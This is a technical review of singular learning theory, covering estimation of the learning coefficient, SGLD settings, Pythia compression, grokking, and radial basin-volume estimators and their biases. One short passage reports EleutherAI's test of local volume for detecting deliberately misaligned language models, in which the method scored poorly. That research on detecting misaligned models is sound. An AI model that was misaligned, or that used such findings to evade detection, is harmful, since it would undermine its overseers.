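The tolerance should be of order 1/n. The best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n away from the true one, so a finer list costs more nats without shortening the code for the data. A much coarser list saves little on the name and lengthens the data code by more. Inserting ε = a/n, for a suitable constant a, into the volume law gives a redundancy of

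λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + (a bounded term).

Redundancy is the number of nats used beyond what a sender who knew the true distribution would need. So λ ln n is the length of the network's description, as in the free energy. The proof assumes that the network can reproduce the true distribution exactly, that the set of possible outcomes is finite, and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability. It also assumes independent examples, which Urdshals and colleagues call a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each full-length chunk of training text as one example. The theorem shows only that such a code exists, since using it would require the volumes around all the listed distributions.

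The link to ordinary rounding of weights is looser. Urdshals and colleagues require the volume of one grid cell to be no larger than V(ε), which gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. They describe this as a surrogate for requiring the cell to fit inside the low-loss region. The two conditions can differ a lot. For the loss x² at ε = 10^−6, the low-loss strip has an area of 0.004, so the volume condition allows a square cell with side 0.063, but the largest square that fits inside the strip has side 0.002.

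A function with a short code under this scheme also need not be simple, because the scheme gives short codes to whatever fills much of weight space. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the output changes in proportion to 1 − w, so f₁ has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it changes only as w⁸, so the loss rises as w¹⁶ and f₂ has λ = 1/16. At n = 1,000 the leading term, λ log n, is 3.5 nats for the identity and 0.4 for the lookup table. They concede that a preference for low λ therefore cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. They conjecture that realistic networks are different because their weights act more like source code than like tuning constants.

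### Ten nearly flat directions or two exactly flat ones

The free energy formula holds as n goes to infinity. To see how much it determines at a finite n, compare two regions of weight space in a network with ten weights. The regions have the same loss and the same |w|², and the prior has precision 1.

- Region A has ten directions of curvature 0.001. Its Occam cost is 5 ln(1 + 0.001n), and λ = 5.
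- Region B has eight directions of curvature 1 and two exactly flat ones. Its Occam cost is 4 ln(1 + n), and λ = 4.

| n | Cost of A (nats) | Cost of B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 27.6 |
| 50,000 | 19.7 | 43.3 |
| 10^9 | 69.1 | 82.9 |
| 10^15 | 138.2 | 138.2 |
| 10^18 | 172.7 | 165.8 |

Region B has the smaller learning coefficient λ, but region A has more posterior probability until the number of examples n reaches about 10^15. At 50,000 examples, A has about 18 billion times as much as B. Someone who ranked the two by λ would therefore choose the less probable region at any realistic amount of data.

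The crossover comes much earlier for generalization than for evidence. If we treat each region as its own model, with true weights drawn from the prior, the expected excess loss on the next example is about the slope of the region's evidence penalty as a function of n. This slope is 0.005/(1 + 0.001n) for A and 4/(1 + n) for B. At n = 1,000, A predicts better, with an excess loss of 0.0025 against 0.0040 for B. The slopes cross near n = 4,000, and at n = 50,000 B has the lower excess loss, 0.000080 against 0.000098. The posterior still overwhelmingly favours A at 50,000 examples, which is the gap between evidence and generalization that Lotfi and colleagues described.

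### Does the exponent or the constant matter more?

Researchers in singular learning theory generally treat λ as the main quantity. Lau and colleagues write that the curvature constant is "less significant than the scaling exponent". Urdshals and colleagues say that degeneracy, not the curvature given by the Hessian, makes the leading contribution to how far one can compress a model. According to *Patterning* (2026), the local learning coefficient determines which of several equally good solutions the posterior favours. These statements are all correct in the limit of large n, but the ten-weight example shows that the claim in *Patterning* can fail at any finite n that matters in practice.

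How often it fails depends on how small the curvatures are and how much λ differs. If B had five exactly flat directions instead of two, it would overtake A at n = 10^6. If A's curvatures were 0.1 instead of 0.001, B would overtake A at n = 10^5. Datasets of these sizes are common, so λ can also decide the comparison at realistic n.

A result by Graziani gives some support for using the constant to compare functions. He studies fully connected networks with polynomial activations and removes the directions along which symmetries, such as rescaling, leave the function unchanged. If d′ directions remain, the exponent λ equals d′/2 with multiplicity one whenever every setting that computes the true function is "good", meaning that each remaining direction changes the function to first order. This is the typical case for networks that have any good settings, so two typical functions in such a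 network have the same λ and only the constant can differ between them. At settings that are not good, only r < d′ independent directions change the function to first order, and λ is at most (d′ + r)/4, which is less than d′/2. λ is therefore informative mainly about exceptional functions.

Defenders of λ can answer that, at realistic n, a function close to an exceptional one behaves like the exceptional one. In the network with output b·a²·x², suppose the true coefficient is 0.001 instead of zero, and let K be the squared error in that coefficient. Strictly, λ is 1/2, but at tolerances well above 0.001² = 10^−6 the low-loss region is almost the same as for the zero function, and its volume scales as ε^(1/4). With far fewer than a million examples, the evidence therefore behaves as if λ were 1/4.

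This defence replaces the limiting λ with an exponent that is measured at a particular tolerance and treats nearly flat directions as flat. For a quadratic loss, the slope of the Occam cost against ln n is half of MacKay's count of well-determined weights. At n = 1,000 the slope is 2.5 for A and 4.0 for B, the opposite order from their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues mention the learning capacity, which one can view as a finite-n version of λ.

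In practice, estimates of λ may be closer to a measure of the loss surface at finite resolution than to the limiting value. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that estimates of λ for language models do not respond to sufficiently weak patterns in the data. The sampling temperature sets the resolution of the estimate. Such an estimate may be more relevant to a trained network than the true λ, but the theorems about λ do not automatically apply to it.

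Even when measured at the right tolerance, the exponent is only the slope of ln V(ε) against ln ε, whereas a region's posterior share depends on V(ε) itself. Urdshals and colleagues report estimated learning coefficients in the hundreds for language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and list these values among the problems of current practice. If λ were 300, λ ln n would be about 6,200 nats at a billion examples. Halving the curvature in 18,000 well-determined directions would change the free energy by about the same amount.

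## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

For most networks, λ has no known formula, so researchers have to estimate it. One could measure the volume V(ε) at several tolerances and fit the exponent, but volumes in millions of dimensions are hard to compute. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained minimum w* and measure the average increase in loss.

### The estimator

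The wandering weights follow a distribution with density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where L is the training loss. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it holds the weights near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/ln n.

We can see why this returns λ by ignoring γ and writing ε for the excess loss of a sampled weight setting. The volume of weight settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, so the volume density at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ.

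Along a single direction of curvature h, the sampled weight is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh), so the loss rises on average by ½h/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ). The direction therefore adds ½ to the estimate for any h > 0. A direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼, and an exactly flat direction adds nothing.

This argument works for any β that makes nβ large. The choice β = 1/ln n comes from Watanabe's theorem that, at this value, the average total loss matches the free energy to leading order. The proof for the local version is incomplete because a Gaussian pull towards w* replaces the sharp boundary around the basin. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave to future work.

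At finite n, the pull changes the answer. A direction of curvature h then contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ),

which is half of its term in MacKay's count of well-determined weights, with γ in place of α and nβ in place of n. Directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) add almost nothing. With 50,000 examples and γ = 1, this cutoff is about 0.0002.

### Langevin sampling and its settings

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

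(η/2) · (−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)) + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise has variance η in every coordinate. The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so a step costs about as much as a step of SGD. The gradient pushes the weights downhill, the second term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. With small steps and enough of them, the weights visit each region about as often as the target distribution requires.

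In a quadratic basin, the sampler's errors can be calculated. For a direction with curvature h, let κ = nβh + γ. A step size of η inflates the variance in that direction by a factor of 1/(1 − ηκ/4), which makes the estimate too high, and the weights diverge once ηκ reaches 4. After T steps, the variance has reached only about 1 − exp(−ηκT) of its final value, so too few steps make the estimate too low. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest ones determine how long the sampler must run.

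Step size and run length can limit the sampler more than γ does. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps. By the quadratic calculation, that leaves the sampler no time to spread along directions with curvature well below 0.36, although γ alone would allow a cutoff near 0.0002. The resulting estimate is closer to a count of the sharper directions than to λ.

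Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples before that point. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be significantly too low. To choose the step size, they compute how often an exact sampler would accept the same steps, and aim for 90–95%. A lower rate indicates numerical error, so the steps should be smaller, although their appendix advises larger ones. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*.

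In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues repeatedly estimated the learning coefficient λ for one trained network, changing only two sampler settings, γ and the step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only when the sampler settings are the same.

Fixed settings still leave some distortion, because the cutoff on curvature depends on the coordinates. In the two-weight network described earlier, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the quadratic formula gives 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), although λ is ½ at both. Lau and colleagues found stable estimates when they rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling.

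### Checks against known values

The main test of accuracy uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function between them. They can compute only linear functions, but their weights are highly redundant. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has eight weights, the formula gives λ = 2 if the true matrix is invertible and 3/2 if it is zero. A regular model with eight weights would have λ = 4.

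Lau and colleagues generated 545 such networks at random, with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and produced training data from each. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by SGD. The agreement at the SGD weights matters because the true weights are not available in real applications.

This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the conditions were favourable. The data came from a network of the same type and contained no noise, so the trained network could represent the true function exactly. Lau and colleagues also tuned the sampler separately for each size, reducing the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest and increasing the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all global minima, whereas the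 estimator measures λ at one of them. Lau and colleagues expect little difference between the two but have no proof.

For nonlinear networks, the check covered the sampler but not λ itself. On a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed with a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. Both methods could still share a bias from γ or the temperature.

### Compressing the Pythia models

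Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues turned to compression for an independent check. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps.

The main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. It first limits the weights to a range from −m to m, with m chosen to keep the loss low, and divides this range into n_q intervals, so each weight takes log₂ n_q bits. The critical n_q is the smallest one that raises the loss by no more than 0.5, and a model with a high critical n_q is hard to compress.

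Within each model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated λ, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variance. However, these fits cover only selected ranges of checkpoints and leave out those where the relation bends. Estimated λ also rises with training time in most of the models, and the plots of critical n_q against training step look much like the plots against λ, so any other quantity that grows steadily during training might fit equally well.

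The size of the effect does not match the theory either. At a tolerance of 0.5, the volume argument from the previous section gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so even for the smallest model, with 14 million weights, a change of 300 in λ should change the precision by about 0.00002 bits per weight. Even going from 16 intervals to 18 changes it by 0.17 bits per weight. The correlation may be real, but the volume argument doesn't explain it at these values of λ.

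Other ways of damaging the weights gave weaker results:

| Method | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with m set to the largest weight | Critical n_q rises with λ, but the linear fits are worse |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Models with higher λ are mostly harder to compress, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-weight model flattens late in training |
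| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as λ rises |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare with λ |

The simplest PAC-Bayes calculation adds equal noise to every weight, so adding such noise is the most direct test of flatness in this set. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training complicate that result.

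The paper acknowledges that the convergence theorems for SGLD rely on conditions that don't hold for all neural networks, and that the temperature affects the estimates, though in theory it should not. The principled choice β = 1/ln n makes the sampler unstable on these models, so the paper uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300 instead. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 nats per token above that of the trained model. That is far from the limit of small ε in which λ is defined, and well above the tolerance of 0.5 in the compression tests.

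The estimates are also far below the scaling exponent near d/2 found by measuring basin volume directly. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare λ only between checkpoints of one model with fixed settings, because they hypothesize that any bias stays the same throughout training.

### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time, then improves abruptly. Grokking is a useful test case because the same network passes through a memorizing solution and a generalizing one with almost the same training loss. Cullen and colleagues propose that the generalizing solution lies in a basin with a smaller λ, which the posterior favours when the losses are equal.

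Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and squared activations to add two numbers modulo 53. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden units, and they repeated it with 100 random seeds. In the baseline setup, they trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums and estimated λ with nβ = 30 and γ = 5. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the held-out sums climbed sharply. They plotted these changes but gave no numerical values for λ.

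The trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same course, peaking before the transition and then falling. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had saturated, when the trace rose again and λ continued to fall. So measuring λ revealed little about the transition that the trace did not. But the later rise in the trace, with no loss of accuracy, is evidence against using the trace alone as a measure of generalization.

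The theoretical part of the work does not support the explanation as it stands. Cullen and colleagues derive λ = ½K(3p − 1) for a typical generalizing solution and at most ½pK for the memorizing solution, where K is the number of hidden units and p the modulus. With K = 1,024 and p = 53, λ is 80,896 for the generalizing solution and at most 27,136 for the memorizing one, the opposite of what the explanation requires. They note that a solution using fewer distinct hidden units would have a smaller λ. It would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 to fall below the upper limit for memorization. The two formulas also aren't directly comparable, because the one for memorization treats the first layer's weights as frozen.

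λ is defined at a minimum of the population loss, but a memorizing solution minimizes only the training loss. An estimate made at a memorizing solution therefore describes the geometry of the training loss, and the theorem that gives a generalization error of λ/n doesn't relate that estimate to the error on held-out sums. Cullen and colleagues also state that their theory covers which basin the posterior prefers, not how SGD moves between basins.

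### Does a lower estimate predict better test error?

The most direct evidence comes from Lau and colleagues' experiments with ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one at a time and repeating each run with five seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish between those runs.

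This shows an association between λ and test accuracy, but not that knowing λ improves on predictions made from the training settings alone. Each setting could affect λ and accuracy separately. Lau and colleagues did not compare λ with simpler flatness measures in these runs, or test whether it tracks accuracy among networks trained with the same settings. They removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, though they say these were rare.

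On MNIST, another experiment compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, which is designed to find wide regions of low loss. For a network with 1.86 million weights, the estimates of λ were about 1,000 with both methods, and lower with entropy-SGD. With 60,000 examples, λ/n would be about 0.017 nats per example. One could test this prediction for Bayesian averaging, but the experiment compared only the values of λ, not test error.

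The Pythia study measured compressibility, not error on new text, but it shows why a lower λ is not always better. The estimated λ rises over most of training, while the model is learning to predict text. This is consistent with the free energy formula, in which a lower loss can offset a larger λ. Comparing λ alone therefore makes sense only between networks with nearly equal training loss, as in the ResNet18 and grokking experiments.

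## Estimating the volume of a basin with millions of dimensions

The learning coefficient gives only the rate at which a basin's volume shrinks, and the ellipsoid formula fails for singular models. Researchers estimate the volume itself by measuring how far the basin extends in random directions and computing a volume from those distances.

### Distances along random directions

In two dimensions, a thin wedge of radius r has an area proportional to r². The area of a region around a point is therefore π times the average of r² over all directions, provided that every straight line from the point leaves the region only once. In d dimensions the same reasoning gives

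V = ω_d · (average of r(u)^d over all directions u),

where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball and r(u) is the distance from the minimum to the edge of the basin along the unit vector u. Huang and colleagues applied this formula to trained networks:

1. Draw a random direction u.
2. Move the weights along u until the training loss reaches a cutoff, which they set at 0.1, and record the distance r(u).
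3. Repeat this for 3,000 directions, average r(u)^d, and multiply by ω_d.

The procedure uses only loss evaluations and never computes the Hessian, but it needs many evaluations. Fan and colleagues use 500 directions and make 50,000 passes over the dataset to estimate each volume.

### Networks trained to fail on new data

Huang and colleagues wanted to compare the minima that training finds with bad ones that it avoids. They produced the bad minima by adding a term to the loss that rewards the network for misclassifying a second set of examples from the same source. A large enough network can satisfy both terms, so it fits the training data and still fails on new data. The relative weight of the added term, called the poison factor, controls how badly it fails.

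They used this method on the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points on interleaved spirals, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with 531,000 spare images that could serve as poison. Starting from the same weights, an 18-layer residual network reached 100% training accuracy on SVHN both with and without poison, but its test accuracy was 97.1% without poison and 28.2% with it.

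The estimated radius of the basin shrank as test accuracy fell. On SVHN, the basins around good minima had an estimated volume at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad minima. A radius 9% larger in every direction is enough to produce such a gap in a network with 269,722 weights, the size of the residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

Fan and colleagues repeated the test by adding wrongly labelled images to 6,000 correctly labelled ones from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. The minima found with wrong labels had smaller estimated volumes, even when only about 3% of the data was mislabelled, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs with few wrong labels.

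This result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, since training would rarely land in such small basins by chance. But a poisoned network has to fit many wrong labels as well as the training labels, and any extra requirement reduces the volume of weights that qualify. We therefore cannot tell from this test whether the basins are smaller because the network generalizes badly or because it fits more examples. Fan and colleagues' measurements across dataset sizes, covered in a later section, are relevant to that question.

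### An unbiased estimate that is almost always too small

Averaged over all possible draws of directions, the radial estimator gives exactly the right volume. Almost any particular draw gives a far smaller number.

Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid with d = 1,000, and that half of its half-widths are 1 and half are 10. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the half-widths, √10 = 3.162. Along a unit vector u, the distance r to the boundary satisfies

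1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/rᵢ²,

where the rᵢ are the half-widths. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions spreads its squared length almost evenly over the axes, so the sum is close to ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.01 = 0.505, and r is 1.407. The estimate is too small by a factor of (3.162/1.407)^1,000, or about 10^352.

The average is still correct because of extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes. In those directions, r is about 7.1 and the estimate is too large by a factor of about 10^352, but the chance of drawing one is only about one in 10^352. More draws hardly help, since averaging 3,000 directions raises the estimate by about 30 orders of magnitude and averaging three billion raises it by only about 60.

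Scherlis and Belrose show that, for an ellipsoid in many dimensions, r² is almost always close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths. The volume depends on their geometric mean, which is never smaller than the harmonic mean. The paper also gives a formula for how much the logarithm of the estimate varies between directions, but the printed version has an extra factor of d. The correct variance is about (d/2)(σ/μ)², where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the curvatures. In the example, this gives the estimate a standard deviation of 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the spread between typical samples is too small to reveal an error of 352 orders of magnitude.

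For a quadratic loss, the squared half-widths are 2ε/h_i, and their harmonic mean is 2εd/tr(H). The plain estimator therefore mostly measures the trace of the Hessian rather than its determinant, so it can rank two basins by volume in the wrong order. For example, the ellipsoid above has about 10^199 times the volume of a ball of radius 2 in the same 1,000 dimensions, but the estimator gives the ball a volume about 10^153 times that of the ellipsoid.

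Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the largest radius in the sample dominates the estimate and that the estimate grows with the number of directions. They argue that the method still ranks minima reliably, because the differences between minima are much larger than the errors and because 50 directions showed the same trends as 500. The example weakens the second argument, since 50 directions, 500 and even three billion would all give the same wrong ranking. The poisoned-network results are therefore good evidence that poisoned minima have a higher average curvature, but weaker evidence about their volume.

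### Preconditioning, initialization probability and KL divergence

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for the choice. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1, called a preconditioner, which stretches flat directions and shrinks sharp ones. With v = Pu, they measure the distance r along v and use

V ≈ ω_d · (average of (r/|v|)^d).

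Dividing by |v|^d keeps the estimate unbiased. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal P stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor. In the stretched coordinates, the basin is a ball of radius 3.162, so a single direction gives the exact volume. For any quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2).

A network with 31 million weights has a Hessian with about 10^15 entries, so Scherlis and Belrose use approximations to its diagonal. One comes from Adam, a common variant of SGD that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient during training. Obtaining this average requires no extra computation.

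Scherlis and Belrose can compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased positive estimate exceeds the true value by a factor of 10^m or more with probability at most 10^−m. When estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the largest is therefore almost certainly the most accurate. This guarantee covers only sampling error, not mistakes in finding the boundary. A preconditioner might also suit one network better than another, so they report the plain estimate alongside the preconditioned one.

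They also replace uniform volume with the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to the region. Some pixels in their set of handwritten digits are always blank, so the weights attached to those pixels can change without limit and the uniform volume is infinite. They integrate the Gaussian density of the initialization along each direction out to the boundary, instead of computing r^d.

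Finally, the method changes the condition that defines the region. A set of weights belongs to the region if the average KL divergence of its predictions from the trained network's predictions is below a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. This condition needs no labels. The divergence is also zero at the trained weights even if they are not a minimum of the loss, which matters for language models that are still improving. But the estimate covers only weights that behave like the trained network, which can be a small part of the basin of low loss.

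### Estimates for image and language models

On a network with 4,810 weights, preconditioners built from the Hessian's diagonal, an approximation to that diagonal, or Adam's squared gradients all gave much larger estimates than plain sampling. The full Hessian, in theory the best choice, did hardly better than no preconditioner. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the directions with the least curvature at the trained weights are slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region is longest. They cannot say why restricting the preconditioner to the weight axes helps. The full Hessian's poor result shows that the region is not close to the ellipsoid that the Hessian describes, since for an ellipsoid the estimate would have been nearly exact.

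For the language model Pythia 31M, one estimate puts the probability that random initialization would produce a network with a divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the trained one at one in 10^(3.6×10^8). The divergence was measured on only 20 passages of text, totaling 10,926 tokens.

This probability corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, but storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes only 32. A description that tolerates small changes in behaviour should be shorter than an exact copy. Either the estimate is still far too small, or the trained weights lie so far out in the tails of the initialization distribution that they take many bits to describe under that prior, however flat the loss is. The published total is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

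Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoned-network test on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume with and without preconditioning, both on held-out images and on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. In the estimate for the clean network without preconditioning, the basin extended so much farther in one of the 1,000 directions that this direction determined the whole average. The ellipsoid example predicts this heavy tail.

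The poisoned network had a larger volume than the clean one until about step 30,000 of training. Up to then, the poison mainly slowed its learning, so its loss was worse on every dataset. Its volume fell below the clean network's at about the time its validation and poison-set losses diverged. The volume of Pythia 31M fell sharply early in training and then declined smoothly. As with λ, comparing volumes is therefore informative only between networks with similar training loss.

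Later tests by EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, were less encouraging. The group measured untrained networks that varied in depth, activation function and weight scale. It expected deeper networks and those with larger weights to have smaller volumes, because other measures had linked both properties to more complex functions, but they did not. When it trained networks on modular addition, the ReLU and GELU networks had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

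EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could detect anomalous inputs and language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Local volume did poorly at distinguishing misaligned models from aligned ones. On anomalous inputs, its average score was 0.38 (guessing scores 0.5), while simple methods based on the network's internal activations scored about 0.75.

### The exponent near d/2

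Scherlis and Belrose tested how the estimated volume changes with the KL threshold ε. For Pythia 31M it grew roughly as ε^(d/2), which is how volume scales for a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction. The exponent was the same for ConvNeXt at thresholds between 10^−5 and 10^−2. At 10^−6 the poisoned network's estimated volume collapsed only because rounding errors kept the search for the boundary from converging.

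For Pythia 31M, d/2 is about 15 million, whereas the sampling estimates of λ for Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure may limit the flat directions so that they no longer affect the scaling. To test the second explanation, they suggest adding the Gaussian to the cost function as a quadratic penalty.

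The estimator itself provides a simpler explanation. Along a fixed direction u, the cost rises as ½r²·uᵀHu, so the boundary lies at r = √(2ε/uᵀHu) and r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). This holds for every direction with nonzero curvature, which a random direction always has.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, half with curvature 1 and half with none, and volume is measured under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 centred on the trained weights. The true exponent is 250, because the basin shrinks with ε only along the 500 curved directions. A random direction has about half its squared length in the curved half, so its boundary lies at r = 2√ε and the estimated volume falls as ε^500. At ε = 0.01 the boundary is at 0.2, much too close for the Gaussian's falloff to affect the estimate. A fixed preconditioner moves the boundary outward but leaves the exponent at 500 until the boundary reaches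 distances where the Gaussian density falls off. The method would therefore give an exponent of d/2 even for this singular network, so the measured exponent is little evidence of whether real networks are singular.

### What straight lines miss

Even a perfect radial estimate covers only the points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region. In the two-weight network with solutions w₁w₂ = 1, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same curved valley. The loss at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), is 2.05, so an estimate made at (1, 1) leaves out (10, 0.1) and nearly all of the valley.

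Fan and colleagues consider this restriction partly an advantage, because the whole valley may have infinite volume and its test loss may vary from place to place. They show that in such a network the area reachable by straight lines is the same at every rescaled solution. They leave open whether this holds in larger networks, where it is true only in special cases. Multiplying one layer by a and dividing the next by a is a linear map, so it keeps straight lines straight and multiplies the reachable volume by a^(m₁ − m₂), where the layers have m₁ and m₂ weights. If the layers have 1,000 and 100 weights, doubling the first and halving the second multiplies the volume by 2^900, or about 10^271, without changing the function.

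### Checking the estimate by thermodynamic integration

Nobody knows the true local volume of a trained network, so the estimates have no independent check. Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration, a method from statistical physics that is much slower but does not depend on sampling rare directions.

*Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015) applies it to packings of spheres, where each stable packing has a basin of attraction in the space of particle positions. A random walker starts at the minimum and rejects every step that would leave the basin. A spring of stiffness k ties it to the minimum. Define

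v(k) = ∫ exp(−k|w − w*|²/2) dw,

with the integral over the basin. Without a spring, v(0) is the volume V. With a very stiff spring of stiffness K, the walker never reaches the edge, and v(K) is the Gaussian integral (2π/K)^(d/2). The derivative of ln v(k) with respect to k is minus half the walker's mean squared distance from w*, so

ln V = (d/2) ln(2π/K) + ½ ∫ (mean squared distance at stiffness k) dk,

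with k running from 0 to K.

The walker finds the long axes by taking many small steps, not by drawing a rare direction at random. In the ellipsoid example with half-widths 1 and 10, a walker without a spring spends nearly all its time about 7.1 from the centre, a distance that random directions almost never reach. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) describes the same scheme as a free-energy calculation, with −ln v(k) as the free energy.

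There is some evidence that thermodynamic integration is accurate. *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016) also computed the volumes of such basins by combining simulations in a series of overlapping stages, and found excellent agreement between the two methods. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) adapts thermodynamic integration to estimate the evidence around one minimum of a neural network. It starts from a quadratic approximation, fitted to the observed spread of each weight, whose evidence is known exactly. Density-of-states sampling, described in a later section, is an alternative that covers many loss levels together.

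Checking whether a step stays within the basin takes less compute for networks than for sphere packings. A low-loss basin requires only one evaluation of the loss, whereas a sphere packing's basin of attraction requires a full energy minimization. But the walker must spread through millions of dimensions at every stiffness, and Langevin dynamics would face the same limits on step size and run length here as in estimating λ. If the walk stops too early, the measured mean squared distance is too small, which again makes the volume estimate too small.

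The two methods also measure different regions, because the walker can follow a curved valley to points that the radial estimator leaves out. A fair check would have to reject any step to a point where the straight line back to the trained weights leaves the region, which takes several extra loss evaluations per step. The 4,810-weight network would be small enough to try this on, but EleutherAI has said that it does not currently plan to pursue local volume further.

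## Where intuition about volume fails in high dimensions

Even an exact value for a basin's volume would be hard to interpret, because intuitions from two or three dimensions fail in a thousand or a million, and because the volume depends on choices that don't affect the network's predictions.

### The minimum is not a typical point of its basin

The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so a fraction 0.99^d of the volume lies within 99% of the radius. That fraction is 98% in two dimensions but 0.004% in 1,000 dimensions, where more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. The same fractions hold for an ellipsoid, and therefore for a quadratic basin.

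The excess loss grows as the square of the distance from the minimum, so more than 99.99% of such a basin has an excess loss above 0.98ε. The trained network at the centre fits the training data better than almost every other network in the region. The volume argument depends on the functions in a large region generalizing well, and nearly all of those functions belong to networks near the edge. However, experiments that compare basin volumes usually report the test accuracy of the network at the centre.

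Degeneracy reduces the concentration of volume near a basin's edge. By the volume law, if the basin contains all weights with excess loss below ε, the share with excess loss below ε/2 is about 2^(−λ). This share is 2^(−500) for a regular model with 1,000 weights, but 1/32 for a model with λ = 5, whatever its number of weights.

### Posterior samples and the Gaussian approximation

The Bayesian posterior concentrates in a similar way. Its density is highest at the peak, but the volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the product of the two is largest in a thin shell far from the peak, which *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) calls the typical set. *Investigating the Hard State of MAXI J1820+070* (2024), a study of a black hole, gives an example with 24 parameters, where a random draw from a Gaussian posterior has a χ² about 23 higher than the best fit.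 Since χ² is twice the negative log density, the difference is 11.5 nats, close to the d/2 = 12 from the quadratic calculation.

If 50,000 examples determined every direction of a network with a million weights, a typical posterior sample would have a training loss 10 nats per example above the minimum, as the λ/n formula gave earlier. That cannot happen if weights drawn from the prior have an average loss of about 2.3, because the posterior reweights the prior towards lower loss.

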